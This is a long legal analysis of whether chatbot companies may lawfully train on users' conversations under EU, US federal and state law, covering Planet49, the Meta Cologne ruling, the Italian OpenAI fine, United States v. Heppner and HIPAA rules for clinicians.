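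Under the GDPR, consent is a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of what a person wants, given through a statement or a clear affirmative action. "Freely given" means that she can refuse without being penalized. Courts must look closely at any company that makes a service conditional on consent to something the service does not need. "Specific" means that she agreed to this use of her data, not just to something related, such as new terms of service.

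The leading case on defaults is *Planet49* (2019), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. In September 2013 Planet49, an online gaming company, ran a lottery on a German website. The entry form had two tick boxes. The first was empty and allowed sponsors to contact entrants, who had to tick it to take part. The second was already ticked and allowed the company to track entrants' browsing with cookies. A German consumer federation sued. An appeal court in Frankfurt sided with the company on the second box, reasoning that users would realise they could untick it and that the text was clear enough.

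The CJEU disagreed, reasoning that an "indication" of a user's wishes has to be something she does, and leaving a tick in place is not doing anything. The judges also noted that nobody can tell from an untouched box whether the user agreed, because she may not have read the text beside it or even noticed the box. The same difficulty arises with default-followers, whose unchanged setting looks the same as that of someone who would have said yes anyway. The company could not count a click on the button to enter the lottery as consent to the cookies either, because that click was for something else.

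The case began under an older directive, but the judges added that the GDPR is even stricter. Its preamble excludes "silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity" as forms of consent. The three conditions that few UK cookie banners met come from the same body of law: visitors had to actively consent, rejecting everything had to be as easy as accepting everything, and no optional box could be pre-ticked.

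A training switch that is already on when the account opens cannot establish consent in the EU. If Anthropic had to rely on its 2025 pop-up to prove consent, the pop-up would also fail, because its switch was already on and one button covered both the new terms and training.

The judges did not decide whether consent is freely given when it is required to enter a lottery, because the German court had not asked them to. The question matters less for the main chatbots, which do not charge users for opting out.

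### Legitimate interests

*Planet49* was about cookies, most of which require consent under EU law. For some other uses of personal data, a company can rely on what the GDPR calls legitimate interests instead of consent, if its reasons are good enough and the effect on people is acceptable.

In September 2024 the Irish data protection regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, how the legal ground of legitimate interest applies to AI models. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) is guidance for those regulators and neither approves nor forbids any particular company's training. The Board notes that the GDPR does not rank the legal grounds, so a company need not try for consent first, but it must pass a three-step test to rely on legitimate interest.

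The company's interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, not speculative. The Board gives developing a conversational assistant as an example of an interest that may qualify, so a chatbot company should have little trouble meeting this requirement.

**Necessity.** Training on the data must serve that interest, and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve it just as effectively. Using personal data is not necessary if the company could build the model without it. Regulators should also look at how much data the company uses.

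Necessity is harder for chatbot companies to prove than it looks, because they have not shown that they need more than volunteers' conversations. If volunteers' conversations worked as well, it would be difficult to call everyone else's necessary. A company could answer that volunteers are too few, or too unlike its other users, for the resulting model to serve everyone. That may well be true, but the company could test it, and a regulator could ask it to.

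Under the balancing test, the interests and rights of the people whose data the company uses must not outweigh the company's interest. The Board says regulators may consider factors including how private the data is, how much of it there is, whether children are involved and how likely harm is. It mentions financial data as a type that can have a serious impact. It gives particular weight to whether people could reasonably expect the use.

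Here the EDPB is stricter than the notice-and-consent approach. Users do not necessarily expect training just because a company describes it in its privacy policy, or even because the company meets all the GDPR's disclosure rules. The Board also considers whether a chat only shapes the service for the person who wrote it or changes the model for every customer. It cites a 2023 judgment about Facebook, in which the Court of Justice accepted that "product improvement" might be a legitimate interest but doubted that it could override users' interests, given the scale of the processing and that users could not reasonably expect it. The low awareness of training in the British survey is evidence against a company that claims its users expect it.

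A company that looks likely to fail the balancing test can add safeguards, but these must go beyond what the law already requires. The Board's examples include replacing names in the training data with fake ones, leaving time between collecting the data and using it, deleting data on request even when the law does not oblige the company to, and offering an unconditional opt-out from the outset. So a training switch that is on by default can still count in the company's favour as a safeguard, even though it is not evidence of consent.

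### The right to object

People whose data a company uses on this ground can object under Article 21 of the GDPR, but they must give reasons relating to their particular situation. The company must then stop, unless it needs the data for a legal claim or can show compelling grounds that override their interests.

The opt-out switches in ChatGPT and Claude are in one way more generous than the legal right to object, since a user doesn't have to give a reason and the company can't contest her choice. But the legal right may cover more conversations. OpenAI's opt-out applies only to new ones. If OpenAI relied on legitimate interests to train on older chats, an EU user who opted out in July could also object to the use of her June chats, and OpenAI would have to stop or give compelling reasons to continue. Users could likewise object to training that an opt-out doesn't prevent, such as training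 on chats flagged by safety software, though a company's reasons would probably be stronger there.

Neither route removes a conversation from a finished model. Regulators have more power over this than users do. The EDPB says regulators may fine a company that trained a model unlawfully, order it to erase part or all of the dataset or, where proportionate, order it to erase the model. They can consider whether retraining would remedy the violation.

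### Meta in Cologne

A German court, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne, applied the test in May 2025. Meta had announced that from 27 May it would train on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU, and on their conversations with Meta AI. The consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the court for an urgent order to stop it. The court refused on 23 May, in a judgment that Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published.

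The organisation had limited its request to the public posts, so the court did not decide whether Meta could train on the chats. Reports that European judges have approved training on user data are accurate for posts but provide little information about conversations.

The judges accepted Meta's interest in building an assistant that could answer questions, help plan a holiday and draft text, and that knew regional customs. Meta had to prove necessity, but because the proceedings were urgent, it only had to show that this was more likely than not. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), Meta persuaded the court that it had examined alternatives such as synthetic data and that they would not work as well. The consumer organisation had proposed training only on people's interactions with Meta's AI, but from what they had heard, the judges found no sufficiently reliable alternative.

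Several facts helped Meta when the court weighed its interests against those of users. Strangers could already read the posts and find them through search engines. Meta said it removed direct identifiers such as names and phone numbers. Users had about six weeks to object through a form the judges considered simple, or they could make their posts private. Meta had told them this through in-app notices and emails that the judges thought an average user would understand. Most of the German users in noyb's survey did not remember seeing these messages, but the court was judging whether the messages were clear, not how many people took them in.

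The court found that users could reasonably expect AI training only on what they posted from 26 June 2024, the date Meta had first announced for the start of training. It allowed Meta to use older posts anyway because users could still object. But people who do not expect their posts to be used this way are poorly placed to object.

It is unclear whether the court's reasoning would help a chatbot company. At the hearing, Hamburg's data protection commissioner saw a fundamental difference between improving an existing service and developing a separate AI model that anyone can use. Taylor Wessing reads the judgment as suggesting that companies may not need to be as transparent when training improves the product that collected the data. On that view, a ChatGPT user has more reason to expect ChatGPT to learn from her than a Facebook user has to expect Llama to. But the court relied heavily on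 the posts already being public. Nobody else could see the accountant's chat, so a model that repeated it would reveal something new.

The judges also admitted that people who appear in somebody else's posts can object only if the account's owner does it for them. The court judged the effect on them to be fairly small, partly because a detail that appears once in a huge dataset will probably be lost among the rest, which fits the research on memorisation. The accountant's client is in the same position, except that nothing about him was posted in public.

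According to heise online's *Urgent decision*, the ruling is final as an urgent decision, but the parties can still bring full proceedings.

### Health data and other special categories

The GDPR gives extra protection to some kinds of information, including data about health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership and sex life. Article 9 prohibits processing this information unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and cases where the person has "manifestly" made the information public, but not legitimate interests.

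The EU Court of Justice held in its 2023 Facebook judgment that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition on processing sensitive data covers the whole set as soon as it contains one sensitive item to which no exception applies. This holds even if the company was not looking for sensitive information. Any large collection of chatbot conversations will contain somebody's medical diagnosis. Read literally, the rule would forbid opt-out training on such a collection unless the company could first filter out all the sensitive information.

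The Cologne court faced the same problem with Facebook posts. It held that users who posted publicly about their own health or politics had made that information public, so an exception applied. The exception did not cover posts about other people, but the court held that the prohibition would bind Meta only once the person concerned asked it to remove the data. It took this idea from a 2019 judgment on search engines, which cannot check every page in advance. It added that the EU's AI Act aims to make Europe a leader in AI, and that a literal reading of Article 9 would make training on mass data impossible.

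This is the weakest part of the decision, because search engines help people find pages that others have published, whereas Meta chose what to put into its dataset. The judges noted that the question might have to go to the Court of Justice in full proceedings. A chatbot company would have an even weaker case, because users who describe their symptoms in a private chat have not made anything public. It would need to persuade a court to extend the search-engine argument to every sensitive detail in its logs, or get explicit consent, which users do not give by leaving a default setting unchanged.

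Article 9 would do nothing for the accountant. Business secrets and client accounts are not special categories, however strictly a profession guards them.

### The Italian case against OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to fine a company over generative AI under the GDPR. *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (Bloomberg Government, 2024) reported that the Garante found OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, and had not been open enough with users. The Garante also accused OpenAI of failing to notify it of a data breach on 20 March 2023, when some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. It fined OpenAI €15 million and required it to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

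A court suspended the Italian data protection authority's order against OpenAI in March 2025, and a judge of the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled it on 18 March 2026. The full reasons, published in May, showed that the judge had decided only the question of jurisdiction, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). PPC Land, reporting an analysis by the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, adds that the court treated all the other grounds of appeal as "absorbed" and never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) described the ruling as overturning the substance of the decision, but it did so the day after the ruling, before the full reasons were available.

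OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when the breach happened but has since set one up in Ireland. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country of a company's main establishment normally leads cross-border cases, so a new investigation would probably start with the Irish regulator.

ADVANT Nctm, an Italian law firm, calls the annulment of the Garante's fine a defeat on the merits in practice. That is a fair description of the Garante's position, since it is left with nothing, but the outcome helps neither side as a precedent. Cross-Border Data Forum counts the fine as the only final GDPR enforcement decision in Europe on generative AI, so its annulment leaves the legality of training on chatbot conversations largely untested.

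### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would, among other things, amend the GDPR to say that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, unless another law requires consent. The balancing test would remain, and companies would have to offer people an unconditional right to object, which the EDPB treats as an optional safeguard. The proposal would also add an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that ends up in a training set despite a company's efforts to keep it out. The company would have to remove any such data it found or, if that took disproportionate effort, stop it from appearing in the model's answers.

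This part of the package is separate from a companion proposal to amend the AI Act, on which the European Parliament adopted its position in March 2026. The changes to the GDPR also need the agreement of Parliament and the member states' governments. Unless both agree, the existing three-step test continues to apply.

The proposal would change less for chatbot users than its critics and supporters tend to imply. Companies already rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis for training, and the main companies already let people opt out. The proposal would give companies legal certainty, especially about sensitive data. Users would gain an opt-out that no company could withdraw or attach conditions to, but training would stay on by default until they used it.

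### Deception and unfairness in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. King and colleagues trace the American privacy policy to this power, which lets the FTC require companies to tell people what they do with data and then to keep their word.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably about something that would affect her decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. In 2021 the agency settled with Everalbum, a photo storage app that had told users it would not apply face recognition to their pictures unless they turned the feature on. For most users, the feature was already on and they could not turn it off. Everalbum had to delete the face recognition models it had built with users' photos.

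The same reasoning would apply to the reports that ChatGPT's training switch turned itself back on. If an app update had reversed people's choices, OpenAI's promise to respect them would have been misleading even if the cause was a bug. Nobody has established that this happened. An opt-out default that the company openly describes would not be misleading in this way, because the company has made no false statement.

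A practice can be unfair without a false statement. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Surveys suggest that many people do not know they can switch off a default, and those people can hardly avoid the consequences of leaving it on. Substantial injury is harder to show. The risk that any one chat will leak or reappear in a model's answers seems low, and an FTC lawyer would struggle to build a case on it. The argument might still succeed, because a small harm to a very large number of people can count as substantial.

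In February 2024, FTC staff warned that an AI company might be acting unfairly or deceptively if it began using people's data for AI training and told them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms or privacy policy. The warning was a post on the agency's website, not a rule, but it rested on settlements going back twenty years. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company had promised not to rent out customers' details without their consent, rented them out, and then rewrote its policy to allow it. The settlement required the company to get customers' express opt-in consent before applying such a change to information it already held. In 2023 the FTC brought a similar case against Vitagene, a genetic testing company that had widened its data sharing without telling existing customers.

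These cases treat old and new data differently. A company needs people's agreement to use data it has already collected under a promise not to use it that way. For data it collects later, clear notice in advance may be enough. Anthropic and GitHub both appear to meet that standard, since they told users in advance. Anthropic's change comes closest to failing it with resumed Claude chats, which include messages written under the old terms, but users had to answer the pop-up before those messages were included.

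As of 2025 the FTC had taken no privacy action against a large developer of language models, according to King and colleagues.

### California and the other states

California's Consumer Privacy Act is the strongest of the state privacy laws, and 19 other states have passed their own since it took effect in 2020. It allows companies to collect personal data but gives residents rights over it, including rights to see, correct and delete what a company holds about them and to stop the company from selling or sharing it. The right to stop sale or sharing mostly does not help residents keep their chats out of training, because a company that trains its own model on its own users' chats has not sold them or, as the act defines the term, shared them.

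The right to limit the use of sensitive personal information comes closer. This information includes health, religious beliefs, precise location and ethnic origin. A resident can tell a company to use it only for certain purposes, mainly to provide the service she asked for. On its face, that would let her keep a conversation about her depression out of training while still getting an answer.

However, the right does not apply to sensitive information that a company collects without the purpose of inferring characteristics about the person. An AI company can argue that it trains on a conversation about depression to make the model write better, not to infer anything about the user. That argument is weaker if the company also uses the user's chats to personalise its service or advertising. California's courts would have to decide whether the exception covers training.

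Even where the right applies, a company may use the information until the resident opts out. Virginia and Colorado instead require consent before a company processes sensitive data. Where California law does require consent, neither accepting general terms of use nor agreement obtained through deceptive design counts. This standard is close to the result in *Planet49*, but it applies to far fewer uses of data.

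California has also required developers to publish summaries of their training data since the start of 2026. King and colleagues expected little from the law because it requires only high-level summaries and is hard to enforce. The accountant might learn from a summary that a dataset contains personal information, but she will not learn whether it includes her client's.

### Legal without agreement

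Legitimate interests is a legal basis for using personal data without consent. A company that relies on it to train on chats in the EU must pass the three-step test, but it does not have to show that any user agreed. It therefore cannot cite default settings that users left unchanged as evidence that they did. If the company says in a press statement that those users agreed to training, it claims more than it would have to prove in court.

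In most US states, a company can train on ordinary conversations without users' consent or a balancing test, as long as it describes its default accurately and keeps its promises.

The accountant who left her training setting on may therefore have no legal complaint about the training. She can still truthfully tell a client who asks that she did not agree to it, and the client may reply that the decision was not hers to make.

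## Conversations that contain clients', patients' and employers' information

A training setting records only the user's own choice. An accountant can let OpenAI train on her questions, but she can't consent for the client whose draft accounts she pasted in, or for the director whose loan to his brother appears in them. Neither of them has seen the setting or knows that the conversation exists.

A fairer consent screen would not show whether clients agree to training. Suppose OpenAI replaced its default with two equally prominent buttons, and an accountant whose chats contain a client's information read both and clicked "Allow training". OpenAI would have good evidence of what she wanted but none of what her client wanted.

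OpenAI leaves this problem to its customers. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, an organisation that opts in to sharing its API data confirms that it has "the appropriate permissions", and OpenAI asks it to leave out sensitive, confidential and proprietary information. OpenAI describes no check on either point. It also gives some organisations that share data up to 10 million free tokens a day on its smaller models (a token is a word or part of one). A shop that runs its customer service on the API could therefore cut the cost of that service by sharing messages its customers wrote.

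AI notetakers, which record and summarise meetings, raise the same difficulty because a setting in one participant's account can't record what the others want. In *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits*, the privacy lawyer Jennifer Ruehr discusses allegations that Otter.ai trained its transcription tool on users' conversations and that Granola's bot joined video calls without participants knowing.

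Professional rules generally allow the use of outside services that protect confidential information and use it only to do the job, and few would say that an accountant breaches confidentiality by emailing a client's accounts through Gmail. Training is different because the provider uses the information for its own purpose. The American accounting profession's code of conduct requires an accountant who gives confidential client information to an outside service provider to have either a contract that binds the provider to confidentiality or the client's specific consent. An ordinary personal chatbot account is a poor substitute for that contract, and an accountant who uses one without asking the client does not have consent either.

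### What a lawyer has to ask the client

The American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules most US states have adapted, addressed this problem in Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. Its rules bar lawyers from revealing information about a client's case without the client's informed consent, unless an exception applies. The ABA reasoned that a "self-learning" tool, one that learns from what users type, could reveal one client's information while answering somebody else. Lawyers therefore need the client's informed consent before entering case information into such a tool. This holds even if only one firm uses the tool, because a colleague who should not know about the case might see that information in an answer.

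A general clause in the firm's engagement letter is not enough, because the lawyer has to explain to the client why she wants to use the tool, what information she would enter, how others might use that information against the client, and how the tool would help the case. No chatbot company explains that much to its users before it trains on their conversations.

The standard is also hard to meet honestly. A lawyer could tell her client that the risk of a model repeating the information appears low, but she would have to add that no provider has measured it. Some clients might accept that, especially if the tool saved them money. Most lawyers would find it easier to use a tool that does not train on the conversation.

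A lawyer needs a client's consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from it, such as a personal Claude or ChatGPT account with training on. Turning training off removes the main reason for asking, but she still has to assess who else could see the information, and the ABA expects her to understand the provider's terms and privacy policy or consult someone who does. She also has to know the exceptions, such as rating a reply, that can allow a conversation to be used for training even with the setting off.

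ABA opinions are advisory, and each state enforces its own rules. The Oregon State Bar made a similar distinction in 2025 between "open" tools, which may train on or share what a lawyer enters, and "closed" ones, which keep it separate. According to Steptoe's *Public AI Use Not Privileged*, a law firm commentary, American bar associations have also warned in opinions that using public AI may cause a client to lose the legal protection for confidential advice. The senior judges of England and Wales go further and advise their colleagues to treat anything they type into a public chatbot as published to the world. That exaggerates the risk, since using a chat for training is very different from publishing it, but the rule is easy to follow.

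### United States v. Heppner

Professional rules govern what a lawyer may reveal, while attorney-client privilege governs what a court can force the lawyer or client to reveal. In the United States, the privilege protects communications between a lawyer and client that they intend to keep confidential, do keep confidential, and make to seek or give legal advice.

In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, decided whether privilege covered a defendant's conversations with Claude. He knew of no earlier case on the question. Prosecutors had charged Bradley Heppner, a company executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After Heppner received a grand jury subpoena and it was clear that he was the target of the investigation, he used Claude to prepare reports on how he might defend himself. He entered some information he had learned from his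 lawyers, and later shared the reports with them. The FBI seized about 31 of these documents when it searched his home, and his lawyers argued that prosecutors should not see them.

Rakoff found that the documents lacked at least two of the three elements of privilege. Claude is not a lawyer, which he said was enough by itself to defeat the claim, and the conversations were not confidential. He thought their purpose was a closer call, because Heppner said he had used Claude in order to talk to his lawyers. But his lawyers had not told him to use it, and Claude disclaims giving legal advice. Sharing the results with his lawyers afterwards could not make them privileged.

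Anthropic's privacy policy was central to the finding on confidentiality. Rakoff wrote that Claude's users consent to this policy, under which Anthropic collects their prompts and Claude's replies, uses them for training and may disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. He concluded that Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality. Heppner also gave up any privilege over what his lawyers had told him by typing it into Claude.

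But Rakoff relied on the version of the policy dated 19 February 2025, when training on Claude conversations was still opt-in. Anthropic had probably not trained on anything Heppner wrote before it changed the default that autumn, unless he had opted in, rated a reply or had a conversation flagged. Rakoff did not discuss which setting Heppner had used.

Opting out of training probably would not have changed Rakoff's ruling that the conversations were not privileged. He also relied on Anthropic's collection of the conversations and its right to disclose them, neither of which depends on the training setting. He quoted an earlier ruling that ChatGPT users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations they voluntarily share with a company that keeps them in the normal course of its business. On that reasoning, a user who opts out of training still has no privilege. People who see the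 setting as a general privacy control could make the serious mistake of assuming that it protects privilege.

Rakoff applied the notice-and-consent approach in its simplest form. He treated Heppner's use of the service as agreement to its policy, without asking whether Heppner had read it. This is normal in American courts, but the evidence that few people read such policies makes it a weak basis for deciding what Heppner actually expected.

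In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (2026), Justin Curl and Mihir Kshirsagar argue that the ruling is flawed and threatens the access to legal services that AI can provide. They ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator would keep the privilege. A court could easily distinguish the two cases on one ground, because a translator helps a client talk to a lawyer, whereas Heppner asked Claude for its own analysis. But Rakoff also relied on the company's privacy policy, and if such a policy is enough to destroy confidentiality, it would do so for a translation too, which seems harsh for a defendant who can't speak English. The article *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, published by the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association, defends the ruling on privilege. Its title refers to the main difference between a chatbot and a word processor, which is that a chatbot replies.

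The ruling leaves open several questions about professionals. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists a lawyer's own use of AI, a client's use at the lawyer's direction, non-public tools, and providers with different privacy policies. Rakoff suggested that Claude might have counted as something like a lawyer's assistant if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use it. The question about lawyers' own use matters most for third-party consent. Privilege belongs to the client, so if a court extended Rakoff's reasoning to a lawyer who typed her client's secrets into a personal account, the client could lose privilege through a conversation he never knew about.

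### Rulings that protected chatbot material

Other American courts have been more protective under a different rule, the work product doctrine, which shields material that people prepare for a lawsuit, such as notes on strategy. A person usually gives up attorney-client privilege by disclosing information to an outsider, but usually gives up work product protection only by disclosing it to an opponent or making it much more likely that an opponent will find out. Sharing information with a chatbot company can therefore waive privilege without waiving work product protection.

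On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, a federal court in Michigan ruled in *Warner v. Gilbarco* that a woman representing herself did not have to hand over her AI materials. According to *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*, a review of the cases by the law firm Baker Donelson, the court reasoned that ChatGPT and similar programs "are tools, not persons", so using them did not amount to sharing information with an opponent.

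Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, gave the fullest reply to Rakoff in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026). Archie Morgan, who had no lawyer, was suing his former employer for discrimination and had used AI to prepare his case. Dominguez Braswell accepted that the major chatbots collect data for training, but she did not think this removed every expectation of privacy. She pointed out that Google has access to millions of people's emails, yet its users do not lose all their privacy by using it. Citing the study by King and colleagues, she added that people are encouraged to confide in chatbots. She found it reasonable for them to expect some confidentiality, even if they know that a company is collecting and storing what they type.

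She and Rakoff reached opposite views of what the same kind of privacy policy leads people to expect. The survey evidence fits her view somewhat better, since many users do not know that companies may train on their chats. However, a policy could give a company enough freedom to defeat a claim of confidentiality, whatever its users believe.

The judges also disagreed about who can create work product. Rakoff held that the doctrine protects lawyers' thinking, so the reports Heppner wrote on his own initiative did not qualify. Dominguez Braswell noted that the federal rule for civil cases covers material prepared by a party as well as by a lawyer, and that Morgan was acting as his own advocate. Baker Donelson sees Morgan's self-representation as the main difference between the cases. A June 2026 ruling by the Texas Business Court, *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, doesn't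 fit that distinction. According to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026), Judge Grant Dorfman ruled that a non-lawyer's ChatGPT conversations could be protected work product. The user was a company's representative, not a self-represented litigant, and Dorfman disagreed with Rakoff.

Dorfman protected most but not all of the conversations, and he ordered the company to identify every document from the case that it had shared with ChatGPT. Dominguez Braswell likewise made Morgan name the AI tool he had put his former employer's confidential information into. Courts also give expert witnesses less protection. In a case against Shell, a court ordered an expert to produce the prompts she had used in her analysis. If the accountant gave expert evidence about her client's loan, the other side could ask for her prompts too.

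Baker Donelson counted at least eight rulings on AI conversations in about four months, all by trial-level judges and none reviewed on appeal. The rulings that protected conversations concern work product, so they do not rebut Judge Rakoff's ruling on attorney-client privilege. A client who wants to discuss a legal problem in confidence is still much safer talking to a lawyer.

### When a clinician needs a contract

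HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, covers insurers, most healthcare providers and companies that handle patient information for them. It relies on a contract rather than consent when a clinic wants an outside company to receive, store or process identifiable patient information on its behalf. The clinic and the company must first sign a business associate agreement, which limits what the company may do with the information and requires it to report breaches. A clinic that shares the information without this agreement breaks the law even if the information never leaks.

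A case from before chatbots shows how strictly regulators can interpret the rules on sharing patient information. In 2016 the US Department of Health and Human Services announced a $750,000 settlement with Raleigh Orthopaedic, a North Carolina clinic that had given the X-rays of 17,300 patients to a company without first signing an agreement. The company had promised to digitise the X-rays in exchange for the silver in the film. The exchange resembles a free chatbot's, in that the company provided a useful service in return for something valuable in the patients' records.

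Personal chatbot accounts do not come with a business associate agreement. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?* says that neither HIPAA nor business associate agreements apply to consumer health products, and directs clinics to ChatGPT for Healthcare. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* does not include ChatGPT Free, Plus or Pro in its list of products that can be covered. Opting out of training does not solve this, because the clinician still has no agreement limiting what OpenAI does with the information.

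A business plan may not be enough for patient records either. According to Anthropic's *Business Associate Agreements (BAA) for Commercial Customers*, a standard Claude Enterprise plan has no BAA coverage until the organisation's primary owner turns on HIPAA compliance and accepts the agreement. An administrator who knows only that training is off could easily assume the plan is ready for patient records.

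| Account | Training default | HIPAA agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | On | Not offered |
| ChatGPT Business | Off | Not on OpenAI's list |
| ChatGPT for Healthcare | Off | Available |
| OpenAI's API | Off | Available to eligible organisations that accept it |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | On | Not offered |
| Claude Enterprise | Off | Available after the owner activates it |

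Doctors who work alone have some options. OpenAI's list includes ChatGPT for Clinicians, and OpenAI does not require an enterprise contract to sign an agreement for its API. However, customers who want to sign up without OpenAI's help need an established history of using the API.

A doctor can also remove the identifying details before typing. HIPAA no longer applies if she takes out 18 kinds of identifier, including names, exact dates and most locations, and does not know that what remains could identify the patient. This works well for common conditions, but a patient with an unusual condition in a small town may still be identifiable. Asking a question that doesn't involve a particular patient, such as which drugs interact with a common blood thinner, avoids most of this problem.

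### What health products promise about training

HIPAA protects information according to who holds it. A doctor's copy of a test result is covered, but if the patient pastes his own copy into a consumer chatbot, HIPAA usually does not apply to the company that receives it. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, makes this point in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) and adds that each company sets its own rules for health data. The patient therefore depends on the company's promises, and OpenAI has changed one of its own within a year.

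On 7 January 2026, OpenAI announced a separate space in ChatGPT where people could connect medical records and fitness apps (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). OpenAI promised not to train its foundation models, the large general models behind its products, on conversations in that space, whatever the user's training setting. Among early users, more than 70 percent of health conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT, where the ordinary training setting applied.

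In July OpenAI made Health in ChatGPT available to adults across the United States and let people use their connected records in any conversation. OpenAI promised in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) not to train on connected records, or on conversations that used them, "regardless of the model-training setting you choose". This was a strong protection for people who connected their records, because it covered the conversations where they were most likely to discuss them.

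OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, is much weaker. OpenAI still promises not to train on the connected data itself, but it may now train on conversations that refer to the data if the user's settings allow it, and on personal plans they do by default. If a woman connects her medical records and asks ChatGPT why her cholesterol has risen, OpenAI promises not to train on the records, but it may train on the reply that quotes her results and discusses her medication.

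OpenAI says the new rule is meant to make ChatGPT a better health assistant, and users can turn training off. But somebody who read the July announcement and connected her records had no reason to check the setting. The notice does not make clear when the rule changed or how it affects older conversations. If OpenAI trained on conversations from the months when it had promised not to, the FTC could raise the same objection it made to Gateway Learning's rewritten privacy policy.

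Even when a patient knowingly allows training, the conversation may contain other people's information. A conversation about a woman's risk of breast cancer, for example, may include her mother's diagnosis and her sister's test results. OpenAI's notice mentions family health history among the information the company collects.

Anthropic also promised not to train on users' health data when it introduced health connections for Claude in January 2026. These promises are valuable, and companies can make them voluntarily. But a company can end them by revising its terms, whereas a clinic's agreement binds the provider until the clinic agrees to change it or the contract ends.

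### Work material in personal accounts

Employees also have a duty of confidentiality, usually under their employment contracts. If an engineer pastes her employer's unreleased code into a personal account, her own training setting determines whether the provider may train on it, even though the code belongs to the employer.

Nobody has a good measurement of how often this happens. The best academic evidence comes from a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by researchers at the University of Melbourne with KPMG, a consulting firm that sells advice on AI. Almost half of the employees who used AI at work said they had uploaded company information to public AI tools. Some of them may have turned training off first, and "company information" can include information that is hardly secret. But people also tend to under-report conduct that their employer might punish.

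Vendors' figures are higher but less reliable. Cyberhaven, which sells software that stops employees from leaking data, reported in 2024 that about three-quarters of workplace use of ChatGPT went through accounts the employer did not control. For legal documents that employees put into AI tools, the share was more than 80 percent. Cyberhaven observed what people did instead of asking them, which is an advantage. But it sampled only companies that had its software, it profits when employers worry about leaks, and many employers have bought business plans since then.

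The two figures measure different things, so they can't be combined into one rate, but they suggest that work material is common in personal accounts. The default matters a great deal for those accounts because few users know that they can opt out, as Grosse and Ebert found in Britain.

Employers are partly to blame when employees put confidential information into personal AI accounts. Employees who have no approved tool, or a worse one than they use at home, have a reason to use their own accounts. Samsung banned generative AI on company devices in 2023 after staff uploaded sensitive code to ChatGPT. Such a ban is simple, but it can't stop employees from using their own phones.

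WSU took a more workable approach to Copilot by supplying licences on which GitHub does not train. Anyone who uses a personal plan instead must disable training and get the university's written approval. The approval is the more important condition because it returns the decision to the university, which has rights in the code. But the university has no obvious way to check the training setting in a personal account, so the rule relies heavily on staff knowing about it and following it. The rule also covers only code and only one product.

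### The gap between plans

A large accounting firm and a sole practitioner may handle the same kind of client file under different terms. The firm's lawyers can negotiate a contract that keeps training off, limits storage and binds the provider to confidentiality, and its employees get these terms without doing anything. A sole practitioner who buys a personal plan has training on by default and has to find the setting to turn it off herself.

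Providers set the training default by account type, which is a poor guide to how sensitive a conversation is. A large firm's invitation to its summer party is excluded from training by default, while a sole practitioner's notes on a divorce may be included. GitHub is a partial exception because it excludes repositories that an enterprise owns, so the exclusion depends on who owns the code rather than on the user's plan.

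Dominguez Braswell addressed this gap in Morgan's case. Morgan's former employer, V2X, had to share confidential documents with him for the lawsuit and wanted to keep them out of AI tools that might train on them. Such documents can include personnel and medical information about other people. Morgan complained that a strict rule would put him at a disadvantage because V2X's lawyers had their own AI systems. He proposed allowing any secure system whose terms ruled out training and human review. V2X proposed longer and more technical wording.

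She wrote her own rule. Nobody in the case may put confidential information into an AI tool unless a contract prohibits the provider from:

- storing or using the information to train or improve its model
- disclosing it to third parties, except where that is essential to running the service

The contract must also let the user have the information deleted, and whoever uses the tool must keep written proof of these terms.

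She told Morgan that this ruled out standard ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Her rule also excludes personal accounts with the training setting turned off, which is sensible because the exceptions still apply and the provider can still store and disclose the conversation.

Dominguez Braswell admitted that the rule would bar the parties from using most, if not all, free and cheap AI tools with this material, and that this would disadvantage people without lawyers. Business accounts that met her conditions might be available only to organisations, or at a price such people could not pay. She imposed the rule anyway because she considered the risk to confidential information real. Morgan could still use AI for anything that did not involve uploading confidential information.

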